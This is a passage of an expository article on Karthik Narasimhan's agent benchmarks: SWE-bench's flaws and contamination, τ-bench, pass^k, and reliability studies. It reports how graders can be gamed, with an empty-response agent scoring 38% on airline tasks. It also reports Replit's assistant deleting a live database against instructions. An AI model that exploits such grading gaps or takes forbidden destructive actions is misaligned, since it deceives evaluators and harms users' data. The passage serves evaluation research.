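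*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) treats interfaces like SWE-agent's as a temporary fix for software designed around people, and proposes redesigning the software itself so that agents can use it directly.

### What became of SWE-bench

These scores are now out of date. By 2024 the benchmark's faults had become a concern. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) explains that some tests were too specific and some issues were too vague to show what the programmer wanted. OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team on a cleaner version, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented as a subset that people had checked. Scores on this subset became standard in announcements of new models.

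Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), published in February, cites faulty tests and leaked answers. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The share in the whole set was probably lower, since these were problems that a strong model had trouble with. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) describes two kinds of fault. Some tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over a detail that the issue never mentioned, such as the name of a function. Others were too wide and checked for behaviour that the issue had not asked for. Both problems arose because the team built the tasks from tests that programmers had written to check their own fixes, not to grade other people's.

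The leaks were harder to repair. The issues and their solutions had been public for years, and models train on public text. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports that three companies' models had memorised some of the original fixes well enough to repeat them: Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The article also raises a possible strategic motive for OpenAI, since contamination can make a company's rivals look better than they are, though OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 was contaminated too.

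Jimenez and colleagues had checked for this problem in 2023 by comparing scores on issues from before and after the start of that year. Most models did about equally well on both, but GPT-4, which the team ran on only a quarter of the tasks, solved 1.96% of the older issues and none of the newer ones. They suggested adding new issues over time so that researchers could test each model on problems that arose after its training. The industry instead competed on a fixed set for a year and a half.

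OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement. The best score on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

Laboratories still report scores from this family of benchmarks, but now with warnings. Ganhotra points to OpenAI's April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5, which attaches a note about evidence of memorisation to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score, and to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, which has a similar footnote covering Verified and Pro. Both companies also report results on private tests that outsiders cannot check. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with a record of what reviewers found wrong with the benchmark, and notes that OpenAI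 has not released its verdicts on individual tasks.

When the best model solved 2% of the benchmark's tasks, a few leaked answers or bad tests could not have changed the conclusion that models were poor at this work. These faults matter much more when scores are high and companies compete over a few percentage points.

### The people

Only Yao and Narasimhan worked on all seven projects, from WebShop to SWE-agent. Some of the same authors later made tau-bench, a test of customer service agents. Thomas Griffiths, a Princeton cognitive scientist, co-wrote Tree of Thoughts and CoALA. Yang was using a Stanford address by the time of the SWE-agent paper, which still lists Princeton as the authors' affiliation.

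Author order gives some idea of Narasimhan's role. In computer science, the person listed last is usually a senior researcher who supervised the work. Narasimhan is listed last on WebShop, Tree of Thoughts and SWE-bench. Yuan Cao of Google is last on ReAct, Griffiths on CoALA, and Ofir Press, another Princeton researcher, on SWE-agent. Students led most of these projects, and Narasimhan was one of several senior researchers involved.

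His group also worked on topics besides agents. Vishvak Murahari was first author of DataMUX (2022), a method for processing several inputs through a neural network at once, and Jimenez was a co-author. Ameet Deshpande was first author of a 2023 study of the toxic language ChatGPT produces when users assign it a persona.

In May 2026 Narasimhan posted that 11 PhD students had received their doctorates in the group he leads with Danqi Chen and Sanjeev Arora. That count covers the whole group, not just his own students. Shared papers don't establish who advised whom either. Howard Chen, for example, published with both Narasimhan and Danqi Chen.

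## Sierra and the measurement of reliability

Sierra sells AI agents that answer calls and messages from the customers of large companies. Bret Taylor, who also chairs OpenAI's board, founded it with Clay Bavor, a former Google executive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents*, reports that Sierra's annual recurring revenue passed $400 million in October 2026. Sierra charges for outcomes, such as a resolved problem or a paid insurance claim, so it has a direct financial interest in agents that complete their tasks.

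Narasimhan became Sierra's head of research in 2023, before the company launched in early 2024. His main published work there is τ-bench, a test of AI customer service agents, and its successors. The τ (tau) stands for "tool-agent-user".

Sources disagree about when he left Sierra. His biography on Snorkel AI's website dates the job to 2023–25, and by mid-2026 his X profile listed Sierra among his former posts. Sierra's author page still listed him as head of research in August 2026. The affiliations on his papers fit the earlier date. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists him at Sierra in June 2025, while *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) lists him only at Princeton in March 2026, although his three co-authors were at Sierra. He probably left around the end of 2025, and Sierra's page is probably out of date, but no announcement confirms this.

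### How τ-bench works

WebShop and SWE-bench give an agent its whole task at the start, but a customer service agent has to ask customers what they want and refuse requests that break company rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests this kind of work. Shunyu Yao worked on it as an intern at Sierra, and his co-authors were Pedram Razavi, Narasimhan and Noah Shinn, who had led Reflexion.

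The retail version has a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent reads and changes the records through tool calls, which are structured requests to outside software, for example to cancel an order. It also receives a policy document with the shop's rules. GPT-4 simulates the customer, following a written instruction that the agent isn't shown. The airline version has 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and more complicated rules, for example on how many bags each class of member can check in.

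In one retail task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The instruction adds that she is in debt, sad and very brief. The agent has to work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell her both amounts, and return the bottle.

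When the customer ends the conversation, software checks two things and multiplies the results:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database exactly matches the correct one, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, in this case the two amounts. An agent that returned the bottle and also exchanged the chair would score 0.

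This check works only if each task has a single correct outcome. The team therefore ran each retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, examined the tasks it rarely or never solved, and rewrote ambiguous instructions. An agent can still score 1 after breaking the shop's rules, for example by returning the bottle without asking Mei Davis to confirm.

### Measuring reliability with pass^k

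Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats the same task, as distinct from its average success. To measure it, the team proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. Researchers who test coding models often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. That suits programming, where tests can identify a successful attempt, but not customer service, where a company can't repeat a conversation several times and keep the best one.

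If an agent attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimates are

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts from $n$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}$ is an average over tasks.

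Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials of one task. Both trials succeeded in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 27/28, or about 96%. For $k = 1$, both measures equal the ordinary success rate of 75%.

Over a whole benchmark, pass^k also depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. Take two agents that each succeed half the time. If the first always solves the same half of the tasks, its pass^8 is 50%. If the second has a 50% chance of solving each task, its pass^8 is 0.5 to the eighth power, or 0.4%. A company could give the first agent the tasks it can do and send the rest to people, but it couldn't do this with the second.

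### The 2024 results

The team tested 12 models. These are the success rates of five of them:

| Model | Retail | Airline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 35.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.7% | 32.4% | 45.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.2% | 34.7% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.7% | 14.0% | 17.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 10.8% | 15.4% |

GPT-4o's pass^8 in retail was just under 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, the figure would have been about 2%, so it must have succeeded reliably on some tasks and inconsistently, rarely or never on others.

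The team read 115 of GPT-4o's retail conversations, 40 of which had failed. Four failures came from mistakes in the customer's instruction. In just over half of the other 36, the agent gave the customer wrong information or made a tool call with the wrong details, for example by choosing the wrong lamp for an exchange. In a quarter, it made the wrong decision under the shop's rules, and in the rest it completed only part of the request.

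In another experiment, GPT-4o worked without the policy document. Its retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests that common sense was enough for most of the retail tasks it could solve. Its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, because airline rules, such as those on baggage, are hard to guess.

In this setting, ReAct, a method from Narasimhan's Princeton work, scored lower than the models' built-in format for tool calls. The team left out Reflexion, another method from that work, because it relies on learning from failed attempts and a real agent gets only one chance with each customer.

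### Successors and later scores

Scores have since risen considerably. Sierra reported in an undated follow-up post that the best models had passed 80% on retail tasks, and that Anthropic had used both the benchmark and pass^k to present its Claude models. In March 2026, Ray and colleagues reported that GPT-5 averaged 85% across retail, airline and a newer set of telecom tasks. These are success rates for single attempts, so they don't show how often a model would succeed eight times in a row.

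The telecom tasks come from τ²-bench, in which the customer can also use tools. An agent fixing a phone's data connection may have to talk the customer through turning off airplane mode, which it cannot do itself. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%. Barres and colleagues found that success rates were about 20 percentage points lower when agents had to guide a customer than when they controlled every tool themselves.

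τ-Voice moves the tasks to spoken conversation, in which both sides can talk at once. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31–51% of the tasks with clear audio and American accents, and 26–38% with background noise, interruptions and a range of accents. Accents did the most damage overall, though they cost xAI's agent far more than Google's. *τ-Multilingual* (2026) extends the voice tests to more languages. Another addition from 2026, τ-Knowledge, tests agents that have to search a company's documents for what they need.

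### Criticisms and repairs

Barres and colleagues found errors by the simulated customer in 40% of the retail conversations they checked, and critical errors in 12%. Yao and colleagues had argued in 2024 that real customers also make mistakes and that agents should cope with them. That defence is weaker for pass^k, because one failed conversation makes the whole set of k a failure. If critical errors occurred at random and each caused a failure, even a perfect agent would have a pass^8 of only 36% in retail.

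τ²-bench reduces the problem by limiting what the customer can do. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks has a mock phone, and its answers depend on the phone's actual state. This lowered the error rate to 16%, with critical errors in 6%. On the same assumptions, a perfect agent's pass^8 would be 61%, which is still a low ceiling for a test of reliability.

The answer keys were also faulty. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite an outside review that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. When they tested models on only the 26 sound tasks, success rates rose substantially. Sierra has publicly asked for corrections to the benchmark. For the telecom tasks, its researchers switched to a program that combines small faults, such as airplane mode being on, into larger problems, then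 checks that the listed solution fixes them. The program produced 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

Another fault concerns requests that the agent should refuse. If a customer asks for a ticket change that the rules forbid, the correct final database is the original one, so an agent that does nothing will match it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than GPT-4o, and 6% on the retail tasks. It would also have beaten GPT-4o on pass^8 in the airline tasks, because it does the same thing every time and its score doesn't drop over repeated trials.

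This undermines the 2024 airline results far more than the retail results. It is still legitimate to test whether an agent refuses a request, but the test has to distinguish a reasoned refusal from silence. In telecom, the program also checks that each problem remains unsolved until every step of the solution is complete, so an agent that does nothing gets no credit.

Sierra's commercial interest is harder to remove. Its 2024 launch post, *τ-Bench*, reports that simple agents perform poorly and that companies need more sophisticated designs. The post ends by promoting Sierra's own agents as more capable, without giving their scores on the test. However, Sierra published the code and data, which let outsiders find the faults. Other researchers have also adopted the method. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a separate benchmark for voice agents, uses pass^k and the check of the final database, and credits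 τ-bench with introducing both.

### Whether reliability lags behind average success

Rabanser and colleagues, another Princeton team, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, and also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. Over that period the models' average success rose steadily, but their combined reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended research and file-handling tasks.

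Their measure of consistency for a task with success rate $\hat{p}$ is $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$, which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent with 6 successes in 8 trials would score 0.25. Unlike pass^k, this measure separates consistency from ability. By this measure, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

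The study covers only two benchmarks, and its combined score depends on the team's choice of weights. But Microsoft's Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks that also checks the final records, shows a similar gap. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 succeeded 66.5% of the time on average but had a pass^20 of 47.5%, while Kimi-K3 fell from 57.4% to 17.6%. The two models were 9 points apart on average success but 30 points apart on pass^20, so a company comparing only their averages would underestimate the difference in reliability.

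These figures also suggest that the best models have become more consistent, though reliability seems to lag behind average success. Claude Opus 5 kept about 70% of its average score over 20 attempts, while GPT-4o in 2024 kept about 40% over only eight. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough.

Microsoft has also used this kind of check for training. *ThinkingBox* (Jaloza, 2026) describes reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on the final records. This resembles Narasimhan's work at MIT, where a game's scoring rule replaced labelled examples.

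### His views on measuring agents

Narasimhan's clearest public position is that companies should test agents realistically before deploying them. VentureBeat credits him with the passage in Sierra's launch post that makes this argument. He criticised existing benchmarks, including his own SWE-bench, for giving the agent all the information at once and for reporting only average performance. He also wanted future tests to cover an agent's tone and style, which the database check does not measure.

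The case for this position is strongest where nobody reviews the agent's work. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the public summary of the study by Rabanser and colleagues, distinguishes such agents from those whose work a person checks. A programmer can discard a bad suggestion from a coding assistant, but a customer service agent may send a mistaken refund before anyone can stop it. An agent that fails unpredictably in 10% of cases could therefore be useful in the first job and unacceptable in the second.

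### Safety research

Narasimhan had worked on rules for agents before he joined Sierra. POLCO, a 2021 system that his web page lists among his research highlights, uses reinforcement learning to train agents under safety constraints written in plain language. Such constraints usually have to be written in mathematical form, which takes an expert. One network reads a rule, such as a limit on how often the agent may touch lava, and identifies the situations it forbids. A second network learns to earn rewards while avoiding those situations. τ-bench's policy documents pose a similar problem, but the agent must follow the rules without being trained on them.

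Narasimhan's 2023 study with Ameet Deshpande found that assigning ChatGPT a persona could make its output up to six times as toxic, depending on the persona, and that the output targeted some groups more than others. A company that tested only the default setting would have missed most of this.

His project for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, aims to create tests of software agents' reliability and consistency, with a focus on possible catastrophic failures. The funder compares the approach to ToolEmu, which uses a language model to imitate the tools an agent calls, so that researchers can observe dangerous actions without causing harm. The funder first listed the project under its AI Safety Science programme and later under Science of Trustworthy AI.

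The project also considers the severity of failures, which pass^k leaves out. An agent that sends a refund to the wrong card and an agent that deletes the whole customer database both score 0. Rabanser and colleagues mention a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They keep safety out of their combined score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

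The Schmidt project concerns failures of particular software systems, and the funder's description does not mention risks to humanity. Narasimhan has made no known statement on extreme risks from AI or on AI regulation. His 2019 remarks on general intelligence were about how to define it and when it might be considered achieved, so they don't reveal a view on either subject.
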